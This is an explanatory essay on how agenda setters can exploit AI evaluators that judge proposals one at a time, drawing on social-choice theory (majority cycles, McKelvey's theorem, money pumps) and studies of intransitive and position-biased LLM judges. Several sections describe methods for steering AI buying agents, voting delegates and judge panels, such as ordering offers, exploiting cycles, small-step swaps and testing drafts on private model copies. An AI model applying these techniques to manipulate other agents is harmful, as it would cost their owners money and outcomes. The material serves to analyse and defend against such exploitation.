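# How agenda setters can exploit AI decision-makers that judge proposals one at a time

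## What it means to judge proposals one at a time

Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals others vote on, in what order and in what form. Political scientists and economists have studied it mostly in legislatures and committees, where whoever sets the order of business can often change the result without changing anyone's mind. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, trace this observation to a letter Pliny the Younger wrote in A.D. 105.

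Agenda setters have the same power over AI systems, which now compare offers, grade the outputs of other systems and vote on behalf of the people who deploy them. Some of these systems consider proposals one at a time, deciding only whether each is better than the current option. Such a system can judge every proposal correctly and still reach an outcome its owner would have refused, because someone else chose the proposals.

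### A room, three voters and a secretary

Suppose a club uses its spare room as a reading room. Three members decide by majority vote whether to change its use, and they rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | café | gym | reading room |
| Omar | gym | reading room | café |
| Tess | reading room | café | gym |

The club's secretary, who has no vote but decides what the members vote on, is the *agenda setter*. The three members are the *evaluators*. An evaluator is any person or AI system that accepts or rejects proposals, alone or by voting on a panel. The reading room is the *default*, the option that stands if the members reject the current proposal.

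The secretary wants a café. Proposing it outright fails because Omar and Tess prefer the reading room. So the secretary first proposes a gym. Ruth and Omar prefer a gym to a reading room, so it passes and becomes the new default. Then the secretary proposes the café, which passes because Ruth and Tess prefer it to a gym. The club ends up with an option that a majority would have rejected if it had been proposed first. Omar voted for his favourite at the first opportunity and got the option he likes least.

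Omar made the mistake of *myopic evaluation* when he compared the proposal with the current default as if no further proposal would follow. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) describes myopic voters in much the same way, as people who back the policy they prefer at every stage, whatever this does to the final outcome. The alternative is *look-ahead*, which the literature calls sophisticated voting. An evaluator that looks ahead compares the final outcomes that acceptance and rejection would lead to, and votes for the one it prefers.

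The evaluator works this out by reasoning backwards from the last vote. Nothing follows that vote, so everyone votes for whichever of the two options they prefer. Omar can therefore predict that the café would beat the gym but lose to the reading room. Voting for the gym would help the café win, so he should vote against the gym even though it is his favourite. If he does, Tess also votes against it, the gym fails, the café then fails too, and the reading room survives. This takes more knowledge than myopic evaluation, because Omar has to know what the secretary will propose next and how Ruth and Tess will vote on it.

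"Myopic" and "sincere" describe different things. A *sincere* evaluator votes for whichever of the two current options it prefers, while a *myopic* one ignores later proposals. Ruth can look ahead and still vote sincerely for the gym, because she prefers it to the reading room and also prefers the outcome it leads to, the café. A voter who always sides with the expected majority, without considering later proposals, is myopic but not sincere.

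### Cycles and Condorcet winners

The secretary's trick works because the group's preferences form a *majority cycle*. One majority prefers the café to the gym, another prefers the gym to the reading room, and a third prefers the reading room to the café. The group therefore has no consistent ranking of the three options, even though each member has one.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The club has no such option, but it would if Tess instead ranked the gym first, the café second and the reading room last. The gym would then beat the café by two votes to one and the reading room by three to none. How much this would protect the club depends on the voting procedure, and two are common.

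Under the *amendment procedure*, members vote between two options, the winner goes up against the next option, and so on until no options are left. The secretary's two votes followed this pattern. Under the *successive procedure*, members vote on whether to approve each option in turn. The first option to pass is adopted and the voting ends. If every earlier option fails, the last one is adopted.

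With Tess's original ranking, the amendment procedure gives the secretary a free choice of outcome:

| Order of votes | Result if all are myopic | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room against gym, winner against café | café | reading room |
| Reading room against café, winner against gym | gym | café |
| Gym against café, winner against reading room | reading room | gym |

When the members are myopic, whichever option enters last wins. When they look ahead, the same order gives a different result, but every option still wins under some order. A secretary who knows that the members look ahead can therefore pick a different order to get the result they want. Barberà and Gerber prove more generally that, with voters who look ahead, the order has no effect on the outcome under either procedure exactly when a Condorcet winner exists.

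A Condorcet winner is less certain to win when voters are myopic. With Tess's revised ranking, the gym is the Condorcet winner. It wins under the amendment procedure because it beats every alternative it is paired with. But if the secretary uses the successive procedure, with the café first, the gym second and the reading room last, myopic members compare the café with the reading room. Ruth and Tess prefer the café, so it passes and the gym never comes to a vote. Members who looked ahead would reject the café because they would see that doing so leads to the gym.

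Barberà and Gerber point out that non-strategic voting has a clear meaning under the amendment procedure but a less clear one under the successive procedure, because rejecting an option there does not lead to any single named alternative. Members who approved an option only if they preferred it to everything still to come would reject the café and get the gym. The result above depends on members comparing each proposal with the option that stands if everything else fails, which is what myopic evaluation means throughout this discussion.

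Agendas also differ in when the default enters the voting. In what economists call a forward agenda, the default enters at the start, as the reading room did in the secretary's original plan, and each proposal that passes becomes the new default. In a backward agenda, the members first choose a challenger, which must then defeat the default in a final vote. The bottom row of the table is a backward agenda, and it protects the reading room when the members are myopic.

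The setter may also lay down the whole sequence of proposals before any vote (a *fixed agenda*) or choose each proposal after seeing how the earlier votes went (*real-time agenda control*). Much of the classic theory assumes a fixed agenda, including Richard McKelvey's theorem that a suitable sequence can lead myopic majorities to almost any outcome. Bernheim and colleagues object that many real institutions settle the agenda as they go. In the formal model in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues' *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the setter proposes an amendment in each of a known number of rounds. The members vote between the amendment and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The winner of the last round takes effect.

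### Where AI systems decide this way

Shopping is the simplest setting. A buyer tells an AI agent what to look for, and sellers send it offers. If the agent takes the first offer that is better than not buying, it follows the successive procedure. If it keeps the best offer so far and compares each new one with it, it follows the amendment procedure, with a panel of one. The agenda setter is the marketplace that orders the offers, or a seller who decides which offer to make first.

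Developers also often use language models as judges, having them compare two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. If several models vote and the winning output is then compared with the next candidate, the panel is using the amendment procedure, as a legislature might, and whoever sets the order of comparisons controls the agenda.

The closest match to the theory is the AI delegate, which votes on proposals for someone else. Most examples come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on proposals with tokens and use blockchain programs to carry out the results. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites the UOMI Network, where agents cast token holders' votes under rules set in advance. The governance platform DeGov also offers a delegate. According to DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025), the agent analyses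 each proposal and votes before the deadline, so members who hand over their voting power no longer need to monitor proposals. Eve announced the same service to ENS DAO members in *ENS DAO is Now Live on DeGov*.

DeGov's agent also shows why the distinction between myopic and sincere voting matters. According to DeGov's *Agent Voting* (2025), the agent gives 40% of the weight to a poll on the social network X, 30% to the comments under it and 30% to the votes already cast, and it abstains if these signals conflict sharply. None of these inputs concerns future proposals, so the agent is myopic even though it has no ranking of its own to vote on sincerely.

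*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a voter built on a language model and tested on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the software gathers the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of voting so far and the market's reaction. The model then picks the single option it judges best for the organisation's long-term growth. The instruction to consider the long term leaves room for look-ahead, but the software supplies no forecast of later proposals, and its components are stateless, so they keep no plan from one vote to the next.

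It is unclear how common such delegates are. Event Horizon, a project that let users set up a voting agent by answering a few questions, reported more than 150 agents at work in a large organisation called Arbitrum DAO. According to Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, the DAO let the project's voting power lapse around September 2025, and several companies selling similar tools have since closed. People are still developing such systems, though, and in October 2026 the public standards repository for Ethereum, a major blockchain, added a draft framework for group decisions by AI agents, people and programs. It includes voting procedures and appeals, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* stresses that nobody has adopted it.

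Far more money is at stake in company votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote at shareholder meetings, for its American holdings. The law firm Paul Weiss wrote in *JP Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* that the manager would use internal AI tools to research companies and make voting decisions. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, called the tool, Proxy IQ, a voting platform. The company's own memo, as quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, more modestly describes software that "aggregates and analyzes" data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, so people may still make every final choice.

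### The benchmark: an evaluator that swaps cannot hurt

Judging proposals one at a time is not always dangerous. Suppose a single evaluator has a complete, consistent and unchanging ranking of the options, knows the truth about each one, and cares only about which one it ends up with. No sequence of proposals can leave this evaluator with an option worse than the one it started with, even if it never considers what might be proposed next.

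The proof is short. Because the ranking is complete and consistent, we can give each option x in a finite list a number u(x), its utility, so that the evaluator prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Call the starting default x₀ and the default after round t xₜ. In round t the setter proposes some option aₜ, and there are two possibilities:

- The evaluator accepts. It does so only if u(aₜ) > u(xₜ₋₁), and aₜ becomes the new default, so utility rises.
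- The evaluator rejects. The default stays the same, and so does utility.

Either way u(xₜ) ≥ u(xₜ₋₁). Chaining these inequalities over all T rounds gives u(x_T) ≥ u(x₀), with strict inequality if the evaluator accepted any proposal. Since utility rises with every swap, the evaluator can never cycle back to an option it has given up. This holds even if the setter knows the evaluator's ranking perfectly, chooses each proposal in real time and wants to harm the evaluator.

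A second consequence is that the setter can't achieve anything with a long sequence of proposals that it couldn't achieve with one. If a consistent evaluator would move from x₀ to a and then from a to b, it would also move directly from x₀ to b. The club's secretary had to propose the gym first to get to the café, but an intermediate proposal like that gives the setter no advantage against a single consistent evaluator.

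However, this guarantee only rules out losses, so the evaluator can still miss out on gains. Suppose Omar alone decides, the room is currently a café, and the secretary would rather have a reading room than a gym. The secretary proposes the reading room and then stops. Omar accepts because the café is his last choice, but he never gets to vote on the gym, which he would have liked even more. The surplus is the gap between the starting point and the best available option, and a setter who controls the proposals decides how much of it the evaluator receives.

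An exploit must therefore either take this surplus or break one of the assumptions behind the proof. Written out in full, there are eight:

1. A single ranking governs every decision. A panel that votes by majority may have no such ranking, as the club shows.
2. The ranking is complete. An evaluator that cannot rank B against either A or a slightly worse version of A might swap A for B, and then B for the worse A.
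3. The ranking is consistent, so that preferring a to b and b to c means preferring a to c. Circular preferences open the way to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves the evaluator with less than it had.
4. The ranking stays the same from round to round, whatever the order or wording of the proposals. A bias towards the first offer received would violate this.
5. Only the final option matters. Fees or delays along the way can eat up the gains if the evaluator leaves them out of its comparisons.
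6. The evaluator knows the truth about each option. In Andrew Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a passage claiming that major asset managers backed the ideas in a shareholder proposal helped turn an AI adviser's "no" into a "yes".
7. Each proposal describes a complete outcome. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of a government deciding whether to build bombers and whether to save whales, which makes four possible policies. The proof covers choices among those four. It does not cover an evaluator that judges the bombers without regard to the whales when the value of one depends on the other.
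8. Rejecting a proposal leaves the evaluator with what it already had. If the setter can make the default worse between rounds, the evaluator can lose ground without ever accepting a bad swap.

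## How the order of votes can lead a panel almost anywhere

The first assumption on that list, that a single ranking governs every decision, often fails when a panel votes by majority. When the secretary exploited this at the club, Ruth still got her first choice. But a panel can also end up with an outcome that every member likes less than the one it started with.

### Dividing a hundred points

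Suppose an agenda setter and three evaluators, A, B and C, share 100 points. Each evaluator holds 33 and the setter holds 1. The setter proposes new divisions one at a time, and the evaluators decide each by majority vote. All three are myopic, so each votes yes whenever a proposal would give it more points than it has now.

| | A | B | C | Setter | Votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting default | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1 | |
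| First proposal | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. In the first vote, A and B gain a point each and C loses everything. Because C has nothing left, the setter can win its support in the second vote with a single point, and takes all 34 of B's points. In the third vote, the setter wins B's support the same way and takes points from A. Over the three votes, the setter gives six points to the evaluators who vote yes and takes 102 from those who vote no.

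All three evaluators would now vote to return to the original division, but the setter has no reason to propose it.

The setter doesn't have to plan ahead either. At each vote, it can choose the proposal that leaves it the most points among those that would pass. This gets it 32 points after one vote, 64 after two and 97 after three. If points can't be split, it can never get more than 97. By then at most one evaluator has nothing, so to win a majority the setter has to give at least 1 point to that evaluator and 2 to another.

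No division of the points is safe from this, because the setter can always take from one evaluator and give a little to the other two. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that three rounds are enough in problems of this kind, even when the voters look ahead.

### McKelvey's theorem

Political scientists have shown that something similar happens when a panel isn't dividing anything. They use the *spatial model*, in which each issue is a dimension and each option is a point in the space. Every evaluator has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever of two options is closer to it.

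Whether a Condorcet winner exists then depends on the *median lines*, which are lines with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), when an odd number of evaluators judge options in two dimensions, an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. Three evaluators meet this condition only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. If the points form a triangle, its three sides are all median lines, and they have no point in common. Larger panels meet the condition only if one evaluator's ideal point is the winning point and the other evaluators pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. A small change in one evaluator's preferences can upset that balance.

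McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when there is no Condorcet winner, a *majority path* leads from any point in the space to any other. A majority path is a sequence of options in which each beats the one before it in a majority vote. A setter that knows the preferences of myopic evaluators can therefore reach any outcome by proposing the options along such a path in order.

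This first proof assumed that evaluators care only about distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two evaluators' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, the setter can reach nearly any point, including "Pareto dominated points", where some other option would be better for everyone.

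Norman Schofield published a related theorem in 1978 for preferences that vary smoothly (are differentiable). Schofield also gave conditions under which the path is continuous, so that a panel could drift across the space through many small amendments. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of the proofs.

### Why a majority path exists

The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions with an odd number of evaluators. Let x be the current default and x* its mirror image in a median line that doesn't pass through x. Evaluators on the far side of the line are closer to x* than to x, and evaluators on the line are equally far from both. If the setter proposes a point just short of x*, both groups prefer it to x. Fewer than half of the evaluators are on x's side of the line, so the proposal passes.

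The setter can use these reflections to move the panel outwards. Feld and colleagues measure this with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Call its centre c and its radius r. If there is no Condorcet winner, r is greater than zero. Wherever x is, the setter can then find a median line that just touches the yolk and has both x and c on the same side, with x at a distance s of at least r from the line. Reflecting x in this line increases its squared distance from c by

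(r + s)² − (r − s)² = 4rs,

which is at least 4r². Stopping just short of the mirror image gives up as little of this as the setter likes. By repeating the step, the setter can take the panel as far from the centre as it wants.

The setter then has to bring the panel back to its target. Feld and colleagues show that a point always beats any other point more than 2r farther from the centre. So the setter moves the panel outwards until the default is more than 2r farther from the centre than the target, and then proposes the target.

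### A path with coordinates

Suppose the club is voting on changes to its monthly budget for books and furniture. Ruth wants no change, which is the point (0, 0). Omar wants $40 more for books, or (40, 0), and Tess wants $30 more for furniture, or (0, 30). The current plan adds $10 each for books and furniture, and the secretary wants to add $40 each. The table gives each plan's distance from the three ideal points.

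| Plan (books, furniture) | Ruth | Omar | Tess | Votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), starting default | 14.1 | 31.6 | 22.4 | |
| (21, 25) | 32.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 | Omar and Tess |
| (21, −24) | 31.9 | 30.6 | 57.9 | Ruth and Omar |
| (57, 24) | 61.8 | 29.4 | 57.3 | Omar and Tess |
| (40, 40) | 56.6 | 40.0 | 41.2 | Ruth and Tess |

Each of the first three proposals is nearly a mirror image of the plan before it. The first reflects the default across the line between Omar's and Tess's ideal points, the second reflects the first across the line between Ruth's and Omar's, and the third reflects the second across Omar and Tess's line again. The third plan is so bad for Ruth and Tess that they vote to replace it with (40, 40). If the secretary had proposed (40, 40) at the start, all three members would have voted against it.

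The club also started from the most central plan available, and the secretary moved it away from there. With three evaluators, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of ideal points. Here its centre is (10, 10) and its radius is 10.

### What limits the setter

The setter loses most of this power if all the options lie on a single line and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each evaluator has a favourite point and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median evaluator's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. Any option to its right loses to it because the median evaluator and everyone to the left vote against that option, and the reverse holds for options to its left. With an odd number of evaluators who are never indifferent, the majority's preferences also form a consistent ranking, so the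 setter can't lead even a myopic panel to an option that a majority likes less than the starting default.

With two or more issues, the setter may need many votes. A single vote can move the default at most 2r farther from the centre of the yolk, so k votes can move it at most 2kr farther. The club's secretary wanted a plan about 42 away from the centre and needed at least three votes (the path above takes four). If the yolk is small, reaching a distant target takes many votes, with proposals that swing from one side of the space to the other, which the evaluators might notice. Moving inwards is much easier because the setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the default in at most two votes.

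Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points when there are many voters. They also calculate how far one vote can move the default outward if the rules limit how far each amendment can move it. With a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6 units, the setter can gain 2 units when the default is 2 units from the centre, about 0.6 when it is 10 units away, and only 0.2 when it is 30 units away. But these figures assume that evaluators care only about distance, and the setter who was dividing points needed just three votes to take almost everything.

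The setter also has to know the evaluators' preferences, and the evaluators have to act on very small differences. Omar's first yes vote brought the plan only 0.2 closer to his ideal, and a member who wanted a clear improvement would have voted no. With a human committee, the setter may have to guess members' preferences and how small an improvement they will accept. A setter that can run the same AI models as the panel could test drafts on private copies until it finds one that passes.

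### Why real majorities look stable

Legislatures' decisions are mostly stable, though we might expect constant reversals if majority votes can lead almost anywhere. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability. His own answer was vote trading, in which members support bills they care little about in return for support on the ones that matter to them.

The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied that stability comes from rules that restrict which options legislators can compare. They argued that vote trading can't explain this stability because nobody, including the courts, can enforce the bargains.

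William Riker objected that majorities choose the rules too, so the cycles should reappear in that choice. Shepsle and Weingast answered that changing the rules usually takes more than a simple majority, and that those in power may punish a failed attempt. Decades later, in *Why so much stability?* (2012), they pointed out that a group's preferences can be cyclic without its votes ever cycling.

In Feld and colleagues' geometric account, majority rule pulls outcomes strongly towards the centre when the yolk is small, even without a Condorcet winner, and rival proposers would tend to end up there. But they add that the chaos results matter most when a single setter controls the agenda.

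This is why votes that look stable are weak evidence that nobody is exploiting a cycle. A setter stops once it has the outcome it wants, and the secretary got to the café with two ordinary majority votes and no reversal. If Shepsle and Weingast are right that rules produce stability, an AI panel's stability will depend on what its designers allow the setter to propose.

### When an AI panel can cycle

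A panel of identical copies of one AI system, all with the same ranking, is unanimous in every vote, so it acts as a single evaluator and can't cycle. A panel also can't cycle if a majority of its evaluators share a ranking, because they win every vote. In a panel with an odd number of evaluators and no ties, a cycle therefore requires at least three different rankings, none of them shared by a majority.

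Copies of the same model can have different rankings if they work for different people. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose the final offer and all three voted on it. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than if the vote had failed, even though every game included a plan that would have benefited all three.

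These deals resemble the first vote in the points example, where two evaluators gained while the third lost. Each game ended after one final vote, so the experiment couldn't show a cycle. But a setter able to keep making such offers, with a different loser each time, could exploit a cycle.

Even copies of one model with the same instructions may disagree. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs of items while varying the wording and order of the question. In nearly all cases, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the answers, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it were drawing on almost five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it were drawing on one. On jokes,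 Gemma behaved as if it had about three.

Three copies of such a model could therefore vote according to three different rankings. In Chawla and colleagues' statistical model, each choice uses a newly drawn ranking, so even a single copy might change rankings between votes.

Using models from different companies may add less disagreement than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the number of effectively independent votes was

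9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that on fewer than one question. This suggests that a mixed panel with a shared task will often vote as a bloc, which should make cycles less common. It is little evidence about agents with different clients, who may agree on every fact and still want different outcomes.

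### Evidence of cycles

Direct measurements of majority cycles in AI panels are scarce. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They had three small models compare ten candidate answers to each question, two at a time, and pooled the results. The pooled comparisons still contained cycles, and removing the cycles raised the average score of the selected answers on five benchmarks from 54.9 to 56.1. Individual models' judgments also contained cycles, so the pooled cycles may not have come from disagreement between the models.

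Other researchers have looked for cycles in rankings of AI models, with very different results. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four models on a dataset of 253 items, with one model the clear winner, but notes that cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models and tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank the models. It reports at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. A subject counted if any three of the six measures produced a cycle. These voters are not AI judges, but their rankings conflict much as those of agents with different clients would.

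In a simulation described in *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 AI agents with differing preferences elected a tax planner by majority vote every tax year, and the leadership changed almost every time. A majority cycle could explain this turnover, but so could changes in the agents' circumstances between elections.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if three or more evaluators rank AI responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. With three evaluators and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, a probability of 1 in 18. With more options, we can divide them into separate groups of three, each with the same chance of a cycle, so the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least 43% with 30 options and 85% with 100.

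Real evaluators don't rank at random, and the more they agree, the lower these probabilities become. A setter also needs a majority path from the current default to the outcome it wants, which a cycle somewhere among the options doesn't guarantee.

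## When a single evaluator's preferences run in a circle

A single evaluator can have cyclic preferences too. Suppose an AI agent buying a laptop compares models two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Weight | B | C | A |
| Battery life | C | A | B |

The agent prefers A to B because A is faster and lasts longer, B to C because B is faster and lighter, and C to A because C is lighter and lasts longer. Like the three members of the club, each criterion ranks the options consistently, but the majority does not. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) credits a similar example to a 1954 article by May.

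The proof that swaps can't hurt a consistent evaluator doesn't apply here, because no utilities can satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

### The money pump

Suppose the agent owns laptop A, has $100, and will pay $1 to swap its laptop for one it prefers. The setter makes three offers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | C is lighter and lasts longer | C and $99 |
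| B for C | B is faster and lighter | B and $98 |
| A for B | A is faster and lasts longer | A and $97 |

The agent is back where it started, $3 poorer. It still prefers C to A, so the setter can go round again.

Charging someone for each swap around a cycle of preferences is called a money pump. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the first published example and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A university offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He takes the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. He therefore prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The head of department charges him $25 for each swap, or $75 for a full round.

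The pump works only if the fee is smaller than the advantage the evaluator sees in each swap. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one option to another must be willing to pay some amount for it, however small. A forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, objects that there may be no payment small enough. The setter could instead ask for a small chance of a $1 payment, but the need to produce that chance physically limits how small it can be.

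### Choosing the winner of a knockout

The setter can also exploit a cycle without charging anything. Suppose the agent doesn't own a laptop yet. It compares two, then compares the one it prefers with the third.

| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | A | A |
| A and C | C | B | B |

The laptop that enters last always wins, just as the last option did at the club when the members were myopic. If a marketplace earns its highest commission on B, it can get the agent to choose B by showing it A and C first. The agent is also unlikely to notice the cycle, because it makes only two comparisons in a knockout among three options and would need all three comparisons to detect it.

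### Does a money pump prove anything?

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and most objections are about whether that argument succeeds. The owner of an AI agent has the more practical concern of whether the agent will lose money, so some of these objections matter much less to the owner.

The best-known objection is that a sensible person would foresee the pump. Gustafsson examines a version in which only the last swap costs anything. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work out that if it swapped C for B, it would then accept the last offer and end up with A⁻ (laptop A minus the fee), which it likes less than C. So it accepts C, refuses B and pays nothing.

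Gustafsson answers with a pump that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed for agents that look ahead. The agent owns A, and the setter asks for the fee first:

1. Pay the fee and keep A, which ends the process with A⁻. Otherwise, go on to the next offer.
2. Swap A for B, which ends the process. Otherwise, go on to the last offer.
3. Swap A for C, or keep A.

At the last offer, the agent would choose C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between A⁻ and B, and the agent chooses A⁻, paying to keep a laptop it already owns. If its preferences don't change when every option improves by the same small amount, a longer series of such offers can cost it more than $1,000,000.

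A myopic agent would do better here. It would refuse to pay for its own laptop, refuse B because it prefers A, and then take C for free. Before choosing a money pump, the setter therefore has to know whether the agent looks ahead.

Another objection is that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each might come from a consistent ranking that he holds only for a moment. Davidson and colleagues reply that a preference is a lasting disposition, and that single choices are only evidence of it. They would no longer call him irrational if they learned that he had changed his mind. This distinction wouldn't protect an agent's owner, because an agent whose rankings change at the wrong moments loses the same $75.

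We can also describe the outcomes more finely. Perhaps the agent prefers A⁻ to B in general, but dislikes A⁻ when it could have kept A for free. Gustafsson replies that redescribing outcomes without limit can make any series of choices look rational. An agent could also stick to a plan or refuse any swap that completes a loop, but that requires considering more than the current pair of options, which a myopic evaluator doesn't do.

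### Options the evaluator cannot rank

An evaluator whose preferences don't run in a circle may still be vulnerable because they are incomplete. Suppose an agent is choosing between a laptop and a tablet, and its instructions don't specify how to weigh a keyboard against a touchscreen. Gustafsson calls the resulting inability to rank the two a *preferential gap* and distinguishes it from indifference. If the agent thought the two were equally good, a small scratch on the laptop would make it choose the tablet. With a preferential gap, it still couldn't rank them after the scratch.

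This allows the setter to swap the agent's laptop for the tablet, and then the tablet for a scratched laptop of the same model. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but the agent ends up with a worse laptop than it had. Gustafsson notes that this pump is less reliable than the one for cycles. Nothing forces the agent to accept the second swap, and if it refuses, the setter has only traded a tablet for a laptop.

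How well the pump works on an AI evaluator depends on what its designers tell it to do when it can't rank two options. The evaluator is safe if it accepts only proposals it strictly prefers and those preferences are transitive, because every swap is then an improvement. But when it can't rank two devices, it keeps whichever one it got first, which favors the seller who makes the first offer.

The agent is less safe if it must pick one of the two options, as many AI judges must. Suppose it picks at random when it can't rank them. The setter can then repeat each offer until the agent accepts, which takes two attempts on average, so the agent ends up with the scratched laptop after about four offers.

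Davidson and colleagues avoided the problem by applying their theory only to sets of options that people can compare. They doubted that it made sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. A setter has no reason to propose only comparable options.

### Steps too small to notice

In a money pump, the evaluator pays the setter. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which someone accepts payment at every step and still regrets the result. A man wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay at his current setting or advance by one in exchange for payment, but he can never go back.

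In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the wearer earns $100,000 for each advance. Every step looks worthwhile because it brings a large sum and no noticeable increase in pain. But the high settings are unbearable, and someone who reached them would give back all the money to return to 0. The preferences form a long cycle, in which the wearer prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last.

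Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied that the wearer could detect the differences indirectly. Suppose people try each setting many times and describe how it feels, and they call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The wearer should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

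Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the puzzle, since the wearer may care only about how the current feels now. They compare the case with smoking. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer, every decision to smoke one more looks identical, and there is no natural place to stop. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the self-torturer may be an instance of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, the case would give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

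An AI evaluator that ignores small differences is easy to exploit. Suppose a buying agent chooses the cheaper of two laptops whenever their battery lives are within 10 minutes of each other. It starts with a laptop that lasts 10 hours. The setter repeatedly offers one that is $5 cheaper than the current one and lasts 9 minutes less. After 40 swaps, the agent has saved $200 and has a laptop that lasts 4 hours, which its owner might have refused if it had been offered at the start.

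The agent would be safer if it gave each laptop a separate score on a fixed scale and weighed that score against the price. Even with a coarse scale, the score would eventually drop, and the agent could then decide whether $5 was worth a whole point. It might still lose a little quality between points, but the losses would no longer accumulate unnoticed.

### How often AI judges go round in circles

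Researchers have looked for cycles mainly in language models that compare pieces of text. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge answers to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions such as coding problems and requests for information. They compared the answers of three AI systems at a time, showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. They counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were inconsistent.

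| Quality of the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, was more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and was least consistent when the systems it compared were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was about equally inconsistent however similar the systems were. Much of the inconsistency came from *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, position affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference, so position bias can't explain all of them.

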